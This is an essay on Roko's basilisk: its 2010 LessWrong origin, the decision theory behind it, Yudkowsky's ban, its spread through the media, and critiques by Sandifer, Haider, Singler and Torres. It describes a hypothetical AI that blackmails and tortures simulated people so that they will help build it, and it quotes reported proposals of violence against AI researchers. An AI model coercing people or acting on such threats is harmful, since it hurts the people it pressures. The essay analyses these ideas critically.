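# Roko's basilisk as an emblem in critiques of rationalism and AI risk

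## What is Roko's basilisk, and how did it become known outside LessWrong?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. Yudkowsky's research charity, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aimed to ensure that the first superhuman AI would be benevolent. Members of the community that formed around LessWrong and related blogs are known as rationalists. Many of them believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, a claim usually shortened to "AI risk". Their critics have long used Roko's story to represent the whole movement.

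### The argument

In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), Roko argued that giving generously harms donors' personal relationships. The benefit spreads thinly over billions of strangers, who never notice it, while partners, relatives and friends lose money and attention and retaliate. He wrote that his own family relationships had suffered, and that believing only a select group understands a grave danger "makes you feel like you are in a cult". The next day, he proposed a solution for donors in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The same post gave them a much worse worry, the scenario now known as Roko's basilisk.

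Roko supposed that SIAI succeeds. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew and understood more, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). An AI of this kind would regard every day before its arrival as a loss, because people die whom it could have saved. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* puts the number at over 150,000 a day. The AI would therefore prefer that people in its past had given more and worked faster, but it cannot reach back in time to make them do so.

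Decision theory seemed to offer a way around this. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays $5 more if the other player cooperates and $1 more if they defect, so causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both choose alike. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks like the sensible choice. Yudkowsky had sketched a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) meant to give that answer. Its agents take into account that their own choice and the copy's come from the same reasoning. They can cooperate without any contact, even across centuries, if each can predict the other well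 enough. LessWrong's users called such a bargain acausal trade.

Roko replaced the bargain with a threat. Suppose someone today correctly predicts that a future AI will punish those who failed to help it. That prediction alone is a reason to help, though the AI does not exist yet and has sent no message. An AI that reasons in the timeless way can work this out too, so it seems to have a reason to be an AI that punishes. A threat that works only because the victim predicts it is called an acausal threat. Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and who gave less than their entire disposable income. (Existential risks are dangers to humanity's survival or its whole future.) He suggested that the less generous half of current donors might suffer, while people who had ignored the subject enjoyed a happy future. He conceded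 that this would be unjust, and thought a utilitarian calculation would produce exactly this sort of injustice.

Many of the donors might be dead by then. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the AI would build simulations of them and punish the simulations. This threat would frighten only someone who believes an accurate copy of a person is the same person, a view Yudkowsky had defended on LessWrong.

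The argument is best known for the idea that merely hearing it puts you in danger, which follows from how the threat works. The AI would gain nothing by punishing someone who had never thought about such an AI, because a prediction about it could not have swayed that person. Someone who has thought it through, and seen what the AI would want, is a possible target. Roko made this point himself, saying that donors who gave more out of fear would make the AI even more likely to want to punish them. If he was right, his post harmed the people who read it. One commenter, jimrandomh, compared it to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", about images called basilisks that kill whoever looks at them. For some months LessWrong's users spoke of "the Forbidden Post", and another user coined "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

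The post took its title from Roko's proposed escape, which was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away the winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky also favoured, every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so in some branch the donor would win and give away a fortune. Roko thought this might count as keeping one's side of the bargain. When someone asked in the comments whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

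Roko's more serious recommendation, also made in the comments, was to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people working against existential risk. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates sooner than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He reasoned that nobody should build the AI because it would torture its own supporters, a conclusion that many later retellings leave out.

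### The objection, and how far it reaches

Most commenters on LessWrong rejected the argument, usually because the AI would already have what it wanted once it existed. Torturing people for what they did decades earlier would use up resources and could not bring the AI into being any sooner. A sensible AI would therefore not carry out the punishment, and a donor who could foresee this would have no reason to fear it.

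This reasoning is not quite enough by itself, because it also implies that two copies should defect against each other. Anyone who thinks the copies should cooperate has already accepted that an agent may sometimes do well to follow through on a policy even when it is too late to influence anyone. The basilisk argument arose on LessWrong in particular because people there took theories that allow this seriously.

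An AI's ability to carry out a threat does not mean that anyone should give in to it. If donors ignore threats as a settled policy, an AI that punishes them uses resources and gains nothing, so it has no reason to threaten them. Donors also lack information that the argument requires. The copies in the prisoner's dilemma can rely on each other because each knows exactly how the other reasons, but no human knows anything comparable about a superintelligence that nobody has built. An AI in Roko's scenario would do best if people believed the threat and it then did not carry out the torture, and no one in 2010 could have told that bluff from a real commitment. This lack of knowledge seems to me to defeat the argument for actual people, whatever one thinks of the decision theory.

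### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky replied furiously in the comments within hours. He quoted Roko's remark that one person at SIAI was worried enough about the idea to have terrible nightmares, and called Roko an idiot. In capital letters, he told readers not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might consider blackmailing them, since only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through. He then advised accepting every acausal trade that benefits both sides and refusing all acausal blackmail. He wrote that this should be obvious even before someone had worked out TDT properly and proved it. He said he was banning the post because it might cause more nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive to act against people foolish enough to think about them in detail. He doubted that anyone so foolish knew the necessary detail,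 and was unsure that he knew it himself.

Outsiders who concluded from Yudkowsky's comment that he saw some danger in the idea were reading him correctly. He wrote of "a genuinely dangerous thought", and he told those who might find him as crazy as Roko that the post had potentially increased a superintelligence's motive to do extremely evil things. But he did not write that Roko's AI would come about or that its threat would work, and he later denied ever having believed it.

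Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. In the notice he left behind, he wrote that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The science blog post *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* later quoted these words to a wider public. He also wrote that he hoped everything in the discussion was false, and he forbade any further mention of it. He was treating the argument as an information hazard, meaning information that can harm people by being known or spread.

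Moderators enforced the ban for years, leaving "comment deleted" notices across the site's pages. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Roko left the site, then came back briefly in December 2010 to write that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. The deletions also removed most of the counterarguments, so frightened readers had few places on LessWrong to find out why others were not afraid. By October 2015 the ban had ended, and LessWrong had published its own page explaining the affair.

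### How the story spread

RationalWiki's editors were the first outsiders to take up the basilisk. Sceptics had founded the site in 2007 to rebut pseudoscience and document crank ideas. *Reliable Sources*, tracingwoodgrains's hostile profile of its system administrator David Gerard, describes it as a left-liberal wiki given to snark about groups its editors dislike. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's entry on LessWrong, mocking an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it and assuring readers, "Yes they really do believe that." Distressed LessWrong readers then began emailing RationalWiki for help, and its editors wrote a separate article that included advice for people who could not stop worrying.

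That article became the public record of the affair. RationalWiki also hosted a copy of the deleted post, which the anthropologist Beth Singler (2018) cites in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. The editors introduced the argument as a futurist relative of Pascal's wager, under which people should accept certain ideas about AI or fund its development. They reported only much further down that Roko had wanted to change the AI's design, so a reader who stopped at the introduction came away with nearly the opposite of his conclusion.

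By the summer of 2014, people with no connection to LessWrong were discussing the story. In June, users of the community weblog MetaFilter discussed it under the heading *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), and one said that LessWrong's members seemed to think they were living in a Greg Egan novel. On 17 July, the online magazine Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach gave the story a mass audience and shifted its subject from the AI to the people who were supposedly afraid of it. He explained that the basilisk threatened only those who had committed themselves to Yudkowsky's decision theory, asserted that at least some LessWrong members had done so, and repeated a friend's quip that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". He said he was less worried by the basilisk than by people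 who thought they had risen above conventional morality. After the article, writers could cite the basilisk as a fact about a subculture without discussing the argument itself.

In November 2014, the webcomic xkcd mentioned Roko's basilisk in the hidden caption of a strip about AI. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one user observed that RationalWiki's page was firmly at the top of Google's results and suggested that the forum might publish what its members actually thought, which it did nearly a year later.

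Roko's basilisk reached its largest audience through celebrity gossip. The musician Grimes's 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood" included a character called "Rococo Basilisk", a cross between Marie Antoinette and a victim of eternal torture by an AI. An unnamed source told the gossip column Page Six that Elon Musk thought of the same pun three years later, looked it up, and found that Grimes had already used it. The source added that Grimes said nobody had understood the joke until then. Fox News ran the Page Six report as *Tesla CEO Elon Musk is quietly dating musician Grimes*. Musk tweeted "Rococo basilisk" on 7 May 2018, and the couple appeared together at the Met Gala that evening, as Stereogum's *Elon Musk Is Dating Grimes?* (2018) reported.

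Later explanations for newcomers kept little of the original. *4 Reasons Elon Musk and Grimes Make a Perfect Couple* (Morris, 2018) mentioned only an obscure joke about artificial intelligence. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* described a dilemma between helping an all-powerful AI, which would make humanity obsolete, and risking its eternal punishment. It left out the donors, CEV and Roko's case against building such an AI. It also cut the middle of Yudkowsky's comment, which included advice to ignore blackmail, so the quotation went straight from "you idiot" to the dangerous thought.

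In 2020, the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* called it "basically a meme used to mock LW", or tech enthusiasts generally, while admitting uncertainty about how seriously anyone had taken it. The basilisk suited mockery because it sounds absurd and can be explained in two sentences, whereas most rationalist writing about AI was long and technical, and critics had to explain it before they could dispute it. It also features a monster, and Yudkowsky's attempt to suppress Roko's post made the idea look like something his followers privately feared. A critic needs to add little more. The post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, for example, introduces the basilisk as an unhinged "belief" and traces it to the website of Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk, with Nate Soares. Roko's readers had mostly rejected the argument, but this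 was harder to learn because Yudkowsky had deleted the discussion in which they did so, and for five years they could not repeat their objections on LessWrong.

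## What does Elizabeth Sandifer argue with the basilisk in "Neoreaction a Basilisk"?

In *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic known for her long blog about *Doctor Who*, discusses Yudkowsky alongside two far-right writers and uses Roko's argument to interpret all three. Most other people who mentioned the basilisk after 2014 were looking for a joke or a scandal.

Sandifer raised money for the book on Kickstarter in May 2016. Goodreads dates the first ebook to 24 June of that year, and the full version, with further essays, was on sale by December 2017. The title essay takes up almost half of the book. The campaign's blurb, quoted in kitpower's StoryGraph review, promised a mixture of philosophy and horror, with the alt-right, the apocalypse and a future AI "that wants to torture you". Much of the essay is literary criticism. One backer, owlectomy (2016), mentions digressions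 on *Paradise Lost*, the television series *Hannibal* and especially William Blake, and took the book to argue that rationality needs empathy and imagination to get beyond a very small view of the world.

Neoreaction is an online movement that wants to abolish democracy. Its founder, the programmer Curtis Yarvin, began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. He proposed that a chief executive with almost absolute power should run the state like a company. He called the universities, the press and the civil service "the Cathedral" because he thought they enforced progressive opinion the way a church enforces doctrine. Nick Land, a former philosophy lecturer at Warwick, turned Yarvin's sprawling posts into something like a system in his 2012 essays "The Dark Enlightenment". Sandifer does not count Yudkowsky as a neoreactionary. In an excerpt from *Neoreaction a Basilisk* posted in April 2016 on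 her site, Eruditorum Press, she distinguishes the neoreactionary movement proper from the broader rationalist one that he represents.

### What "basilisk" means in the book

Sandifer's case against Yudkowsky starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a being that predicts people almost perfectly offers you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Your choice can't change the contents, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. Yet people who take only the opaque box almost always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both almost always leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats the prediction and the choice as two runs of the same computation, and it recommends taking only the opaque box.

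In a May 2016 excerpt from *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, Sandifer argues that anyone who lives by timeless decision theory has to watch themselves constantly from outside, as the predictor would. She calls this "dual consciousness", a term she borrows from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who described how black people under colonial rule had one self among themselves and performed another for whites. The theory puts its followers in a "self-imposed panopticon", she writes, in which they might wonder what the predictor thinks of their shoes, their job or their sexual tastes. In her view, Yudkowsky wants an AI to keep him alive for ever as a simulation, so he devised a way of reasoning that keeps him "in constant communion with the AI-god". She argues that this leads to Roko's basilisk, because someone who imagines an all-seeing AI judging him cannot count on it being kind.

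Here the basilisk is a conclusion that follows from a thinker's own premises but that the thinker cannot accept. Sandifer finds something similar in the other two men, Moldbug and Land. She calls Moldbug a failed Marxist in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star. He asks Marx's questions about who controls a society's opinions and makes many of the same first observations, but then turns away from Marx. She found 113 mentions of Marx and 469 of Hitler in the more than a million words of his blog. In his essay arguing that America is a communist country, he never considers whether anyone runs it on Marx's principles. Land went looking for the point at which civilisation and the self destroy themselves, suffered a breakdown and, in Sandifer's telling, came out of it with "an awful, inescapable realization about the way the world is".

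She describes the general form in *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*, also on Eruditorum Press. Horror philosophy, she writes, balances between a first "yes" that the thinker is fleeing and a later "yes" that ends the series of refusals. In these excerpts she uses the word "basilisk" only for Roko's argument. The StoryGraph reviewer nickjagged reads the basilisk more broadly, as an example of the ideas that lie just beyond the endpoint of every supremacist utopia and are too horrible for the utopians to look at. This broader reading also makes sense of the title. Sandifer attributes to Land the view that neoreaction is where Western liberalism "finally owns up to its true nature". If so, neoreaction is a basilisk for liberalism, much as Roko's AI is for Yudkowsky.

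This is clever literary criticism, and the fact that Roko, not Yudkowsky, came up with the basilisk doesn't undermine it, because people often don't see what their premises imply until somebody else works it out. But these premises don't imply what Sandifer says they do. Timeless decision theory takes a predictor into account only when there is one. Nobody has filled boxes based on a forecast of which shoes you will wear, so the theory picks the same shoes as its rivals. Getting from Newcomb's boxes to Roko's AI also requires assuming that people can predict a superintelligence in detail and that it would benefit from threatening them, and Roko's argument failed because of those same assumptions.

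LessWrong's users had mostly taken the first step. In the forum's *2012 Survey Results*, 61.4% of respondents said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and 6.6% said they would take both. Most commenters on Roko's post nevertheless rejected his argument. Their decision theory gave them a reason to take his question seriously, but it did not commit them to his answer. Sandifer's account of the motive is also shaky, because philosophers have defended taking one box since around 1970, and most of them had no plans to upload their minds to a computer.

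### The alleged link between rationalism and neoreaction

During the Kickstarter campaign, people complained that the book was meant to smear rationalists by association. Sandifer answered on 6 May 2016 in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, on Eruditorum Press. She wrote "with absolute explicitness" that Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary, that he is hostile to the movement's worst beliefs, and that she would apologise for and correct anything suggesting otherwise. She explained that she had included him because Moldbug was indefensible, Land was playing a supervillain, and she needed someone who wasn't evil.

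She still thought the two movements overlapped heavily, and gave examples. Michael Anissimov, a former media director of MIRI, wrote a neoreactionary *Critique of Democracy* and called his blog More Right, an obvious reference to LessWrong. Moldbug used to comment on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, where Yudkowsky wrote before founding LessWrong. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Yudkowsky influenced, wrote both a sympathetic summary of neoreaction and one of the most-linked rebuttals of it, and he appears in a novella by Land as "Alex Scott". The venture capitalist Peter Thiel gave money to both Moldbug and Yudkowsky. Sandifer also cited former members who remembered a significant part of LessWrong as vocally neoreactionary, and a larger part as willing to take such ideas seriously.

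The funding is the weakest evidence listed. Thiel invested in Yarvin's software company, Urbit, and donated to Yudkowsky's charity, but this shows only what interested Thiel. The people and the forums are better evidence, and there are numbers to check them against.

| LessWrong survey | Responses | Far-right labels | Other political answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | Reactionary 2.5% (30 people); on a finer question, "Moldbuggian" 1.6% (19) | Liberal 36%, libertarian 30.3%, socialist 27.5%, conservative 3% |
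| 2014 | 1,503 | Neoreactionary 1.9% (29 people) | Social democratic 38.9%, liberal 27.7%, libertarian 25.2%, conservative 4.5% |

The 2012 figures come from the survey already mentioned and the later ones from *2014 Survey Results*. Both surveys counted only people who chose to answer, and nearly half of the 2012 respondents were lurkers who had never posted. Even if all 30 reactionaries in 2012 were active on the forum, they would have made up just under 5% of the 622 respondents who had ever posted or commented. A group that small can still write a lot of comments, so the people who remembered a loud neoreactionary presence may be right.

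Sandifer claimed that neoreactionaries were more common on LessWrong than in the rest of the world, and this is probably true. In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the whole movement at "a few hundred very online people". If he is about right, the 30 or so who answered a survey on LessWrong were perhaps a tenth of it. They were still rare on the forum, so an ordinary LessWrong user might hardly meet a neoreactionary, while someone who starts from neoreaction will keep running into rationalists. I suspect much of the quarrel comes from this difference.

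One result in the *2014 Survey Results* supports Sandifer's argument better than the party labels do. Respondents gave "human biodiversity", the neoreactionary phrase for claims about innate racial differences, an average rating of 2.93 on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (great), compared with 3.67 for feminism and 4 for immigration. A forum of social democrats, liberals and libertarians was therefore close to neutral on an idea that most people with those politics would reject outright. That fits the larger group she described, who were willing to entertain neoreactionary ideas without adopting the name.

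Alexander considers neoreaction "stillborn" because it wanted rule by competent elites just before Donald Trump won the Republican Party by attacking elites, and because the alt-right took over its young, edgy audience. He regrets his 30,000-word rebuttal, because supporters and enemies alike decided that anyone who engaged with neoreaction at such length must secretly like it. He has an obvious interest in thinking the movement never mattered, and later events count against his view. J.D. Vance, who had praised Yarvin's ideas as a Senate candidate, became vice president in January 2025. That same year Spike Art Magazine described Land as "suddenly everywhere", with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson discussing Land's old research group. Sandifer saw earlier than most that these writers would find powerful readers, though we can learn little about LessWrong from that.

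### Haider's version

Shuja Haider also connected the basilisk to neoreaction in Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), which begins with Roko's post and uses the basilisk to examine neoreaction's genealogy. Haider links the two through Land's word "hyperstition", a fiction that helps to make itself real. Roko's AI comes about because people predict it and act on the prediction. Haider compares this to Land's description of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of its enemy's resources, and remarks that for Land "the Basilisk was already here". By the end of the essay, the basilisk stands for capitalism itself. Haider argues that neoreactionaries have only said openly what the mainstream belief in meritocracy already implies.

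The comparison is a good one, but it does not show that neoreaction came from rationalism. Land wrote about his AI from the future in the 1990s, and Moldbug had been blogging for about two years when LessWrong opened. These dates rule out, for the two founders, the claim in a Breitbart article quoted by Haider that neoreactionaries grew out of debates on LessWrong, though it may well be true of some followers. People clearly did move from rationalism to neoreaction, and some had to leave the rationalist group to do so. Haider reports that Anissimov left MIRI in 2013 and opened a forum more hospitable to neoreaction, and quotes Yudkowsky's statement that he is "actively hostile" to neoreaction.

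Haider's account of what happened in 2010 is less careful. He writes that Roko's post caused "panic, outrage, and 'terrible nightmares'" among LessWrong's rationalists, but the nightmares come from Roko's remark about one person at SIAI. He also says Yudkowsky debunked Roko's mathematics, when Yudkowsky objected that Roko had published a dangerous thought.

### How rationalists received the book

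Sandifer reports in *Basilisk a Reaction*, on Eruditorum Press, that Yudkowsky asked people to stop talking about the book and would refer to it only as "[CENSORED]". She was delighted, and wrote that he was at least consistent in his reaction to basilisks. This resembles his response to Roko's basilisk in 2010, but the motives differ. He had already objected to the book's linking him with neoreaction, and it is normal not to want to advertise a book that you think will damage your reputation.

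Others ignored the request and wrote long responses. Sandifer had offered free copies to any rationalist or neoreactionary who wanted to trash the book. The Tumblr writer nostalgebraist wrote a long series of posts, which she describes as a mixed review, nuanced enough that she went back to the manuscript and strengthened several passages. A reviewer called psybersecurity wrote a three-part review, one part of which, "Pwning Sandifer", used her own method against her. Another, socialjusticemunchkin, wrote a parody in about ten parts and deliberately left out Part 9, because Moldbug had never finished a Part 9 of his own.

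The complaint of guilt by association came mainly from nydwracu, a blogger active in both circles. Sandifer replied that discussing Yudkowsky alongside neoreaction no more makes him a neoreactionary than discussing Moldbug alongside the socialist novelist China Miéville makes Moldbug a socialist. That is true of the text, but she conceded that by joining "neoreaction" to "basilisk" in the title she was "obviously" insinuating something. Even kitpower, a friendly reader who stressed that Yudkowsky is not an alt-right thinker, came away believing that his work had heavily influenced Moldbug and Land. Moldbug did write about Yudkowsky, mostly to reject him, and Land enjoyed teasing him about the basilisk, but both would have become neoreactionaries without him.

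A later StoryGraph review by mesh_cos makes a more specific objection. The reviewer had avoided the book after hearing that it deliberately misread rationalists, but eventually found it "not so bad" on Land and Moldbug. The chapters on Yudkowsky seemed pointless. According to mesh_cos, Sandifer quotes the post in which Yudkowsky admits that the ban was a mistake, but leaves out his explanation of it. Yudkowsky thought Roko was reckless to publish something that Roko himself believed might hurt readers, whether or not it was true, and was not hiding a flaw in his own thinking about AI. If mesh_cos is right about the omission, it matters, because Sandifer's reading requires Yudkowsky to be trying to avoid a conclusion, and he may only have wanted a possible hazard off his website. The reviewer also noticed that Sandifer treats Land, who coined the term "hyper-racism", more respectfully than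 Yudkowsky, apparently because Land sounds more like an academic.

### From 2016 to 2022

In her May 2016 post, Sandifer called the basilisk a great story but wrote that it "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people", that Yudkowsky did not believe in it, and that it was not a major tenet of rationalism. She told the story quite differently in a May 2022 interview, which the left-wing magazine Current Affairs published as *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*. There she said that the "AI cultists, broadly speaking, absolutely lost their shit" and that everyone was having "a complete emotional meltdown".

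Other details also grew between 2016 and 2022. In Sandifer's 2016 account, Moldbug was a commenter on Overcoming Bias. In the 2022 version, he found his first readers there, although Haider traces his debut to a different blog, 2blowhards. Yudkowsky's warning about blackmail became screaming that talk of such an AI "brings it into existence". Alexander, whom Sandifer had credited with a well-known refutation of neoreaction, became "a gateway to outright fascist ideas".

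Although speech is looser than prose and the magazine condensed the conversation, the book and the interview use the basilisk to support different arguments. The book's argument is about premises and would work even if Roko's post had frightened nobody. In the interview, Sandifer uses the basilisk as evidence that a community with money from Thiel and influence in Silicon Valley is so detached from reality that it terrified itself with a rediscovered Pascal's wager. That argument does need a widespread panic, and Sandifer had written six years earlier that there had not been one. Her interviewer, Nathan J. Robinson, took the story literally and spoke of how "all these people think the Basilisk from the future is coming". She replied that she did not want to suggest Elon Musk literally believed in it, but she did not dispute the rest.

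Six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she also told Current Affairs that Yudkowsky "writes science fiction" and passes it off as scholarship, and that his picture of an AI destroying humanity had nothing to do with anything happening in AI research. Three years later, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) was just as hostile to Yudkowsky but described him as one of the key intellectual influences on an industry that was keeping the American economy out of recession. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. That November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems able to improve themselves without human direction might be close.

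## Does the basilisk show that AI-risk thinking is a religion or a cult?

Sandifer spoke of "AI cultists" in 2022, and many critics use similar language. They tend to conflate the claims that Roko's argument has the form of a religious one, that rationalists behave like a cult, and that rationalists' beliefs about AI are false. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a sensible community can produce a religious-sounding argument and a cult can be right about a danger.

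### Is it a religious argument?

The anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, a term from religious studies for secular commitments that take a religious form. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she points to the story's debt to older religious arguments, the forum's reaction, and the expectation that the Singularity will be a being with a will of its own. She finds this significant because LessWrong's members wanted to perfect human reasoning and looked down on religion, yet one of them invented an all-powerful judge who raises the dead and sends them to hell. Singler told the science blog Last Word on Nothing that it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" taking up religious categories. She also thought utilitarianism attracted technical people because its emphasis on numbers "can elide the messier aspects of human experience".

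The basilisk does resemble religious ideas, even in its details. Roko's AI spares people who never heard of it, much as some theologians have hoped that God would spare virtuous pagans. But Singler makes the resemblance look closer than it is by using "the Singularity" as a name for the AI itself. Most people who expect a singularity mean the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, which isn't something anyone can worship or disobey.

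"Implicit religion" is also a mild label. Edward Bailey, who developed the concept, used it to study an English pub. The term describes what people are committed to, and most of Roko's readers rejected his argument, so Singler's analysis fits the story better than it fits those readers.

### Pascal's wager in numbers

Most writers who call the basilisk religious compare it with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that it makes sense to bet on God even if you doubt he exists. A believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and loses only some time and a few pleasures if he doesn't. Popular versions, including the one in Last Word on Nothing, add the threat of hell for unbelievers.

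Infinite rewards make expected-value calculations useless, since any chance of one outweighs every finite loss. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a version that has finite stakes, Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens you with an astronomical punishment unless you hand something over. The threat is almost certainly empty, in your view, but the punishment is so large that complying still looks like the better bet. In the paper's example, the victim is an AI whose only goal is paperclips, and it gives in to a threat to which it assigns a probability of about one in a trillion.

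Suppose you would lose 100 units of whatever you value by helping to build Roko's AI, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI will punish you for refusing by taking a trillion units. The expected loss from refusing is a trillion divided by a billion, or 1,000 units, compared with 100 from helping. If you object that the chance is really ten times smaller, whoever makes the threat can make the punishment ten times larger, and the expected loss stays the same.

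The usual reply is that some other AI might want the opposite. Perhaps it hates having been created and punishes everyone who helped.

| What might exist | Expected loss if you help | Expected loss if you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that punishes refusal | 100 | 1,000 |
| That AI, and an equally likely one that punishes helping | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| The same pair, but the AI that punishes helping is only 80% as likely | 900 | 1,000 |

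If an AI that punishes helping is exactly as likely as one that punishes refusing, the threats cancel and you should refuse, because helping still takes effort or money. But if the first AI is less than 90% as likely as the second, helping becomes the better choice again. No one can estimate one-in-a-billion chances to within 10%, so no one can use the calculation to decide what to do. That is a good reason to distrust the whole method, and a better response to the threat than assuming the two AIs are equally likely.

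The basilisk also differs from Pascal's wager in that refusing can make punishment less likely. The AI has a reason to threaten you only if it expects you to give in, whereas God's existence does not depend on how you bet. Suppose a settled policy of refusal cuts the chance of punishment from one in a billion to one in a hundred billion. The expected loss from refusing then falls from 1,000 to 10, well below the loss from helping.

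A missionary who explains Pascal's wager is doing you a favour if God exists, whereas Roko would have put you in danger by explaining his argument if it were right. Pascal also wanted his readers to take the bet, while Roko wanted the AI's designers to make the threat impossible.

The critics are right that the basilisk resembles a religious argument, but rationalists were already treating that argument as a puzzle to solve. Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, described Pascal's mugging in 2007, three years before Roko's post, so he already knew that arguments of this kind go wrong.

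### The TESCREAL critique and the charge of cult behaviour

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader charge against the movement. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some are hopes about enhancing people and settling space. Effective altruism is a movement to use evidence to do good, and longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres treat all seven as one bundle with roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

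Torres, who grew up evangelical and spent about a decade as a longtermist, calls the bundle a secular religion. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), they compare the singularity to the Rapture, AI catastrophe to the last judgement and the freezing of corpses to resurrection. They also mention immortality and a heaven "in the literal heavens". The list has no hell, and the basilisk could serve as one, but the article never mentions it. Torres also leaves it out of Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, a 2023 essay on why they consider the movement dangerous. Their comparison with religion therefore doesn't depend on the basilisk.

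Torres worries that people might act on extreme thought experiments. Bostrom had argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth more than saving billions of living people. Torres borrows an illustration from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If the future could hold ten quadrillion lives, that chance amounts to an expected loss of ten billion, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. A president who trusted the arithmetic might therefore destroy the country. The calculation behind the basilisk also multiplies a very small chance by a very large stake.

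Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk magazine, that Torres is really objecting to moral philosophy. Philosophers often invent repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, because such cases show where our principles conflict with our intuitions. Brennan says that philosophers in the movement generally regard Pascal's mugging as an undesirable paradox and try to resolve it, and that no significant number of people have rebuilt their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI. Most people who worry about dangerous AI think it is likely and coming soon.

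Brennan is right about the main case for AI risk, but people have also used the tiny-probability argument. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls talking, more than ten years earlier, with someone who had been to an effective altruism conference. This person told her that AI had to be the top priority even if the chance of disaster was extremely small, because so many future people were at stake. This is only one remembered conversation, but it contains the argument that Brennan says hardly anyone acts on.

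Brennan also concedes that ethics professors mostly ignore their own conclusions when they get home, whereas rationalists and effective altruists act on some of theirs, "and there, of course, comes the danger". Members talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument before it leads somewhere terrible. Brennan thinks this is wise, since a person who concludes that genocide is justified is far more likely to have made a mistake. But Brennan admits that nobody can say what principle they used to decide where to stop, and that everyone wants to change the subject when the question comes up.

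Torres also cites evidence about conduct. The Truthdig essay quotes leaked minutes of a 2022 workshop on AI safety in Berkeley, where someone proposed "be Ted Kaczynski", after the American who posted bombs to scientists and others, and someone wrote that "we kill all AI researchers". Another suggestion, to post bombs to the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, ended in "lol", and Torres acknowledges that it isn't clear how serious anyone was. Torres also describes anonymous threats against themself, and about ten effective altruists who criticised their own movement anonymously because they feared for their careers and funding. These critics' fear is the best evidence of cult-like behaviour, because it concerns the consequences of dissent. But people in any small field with a few rich funders might feel the same fear.

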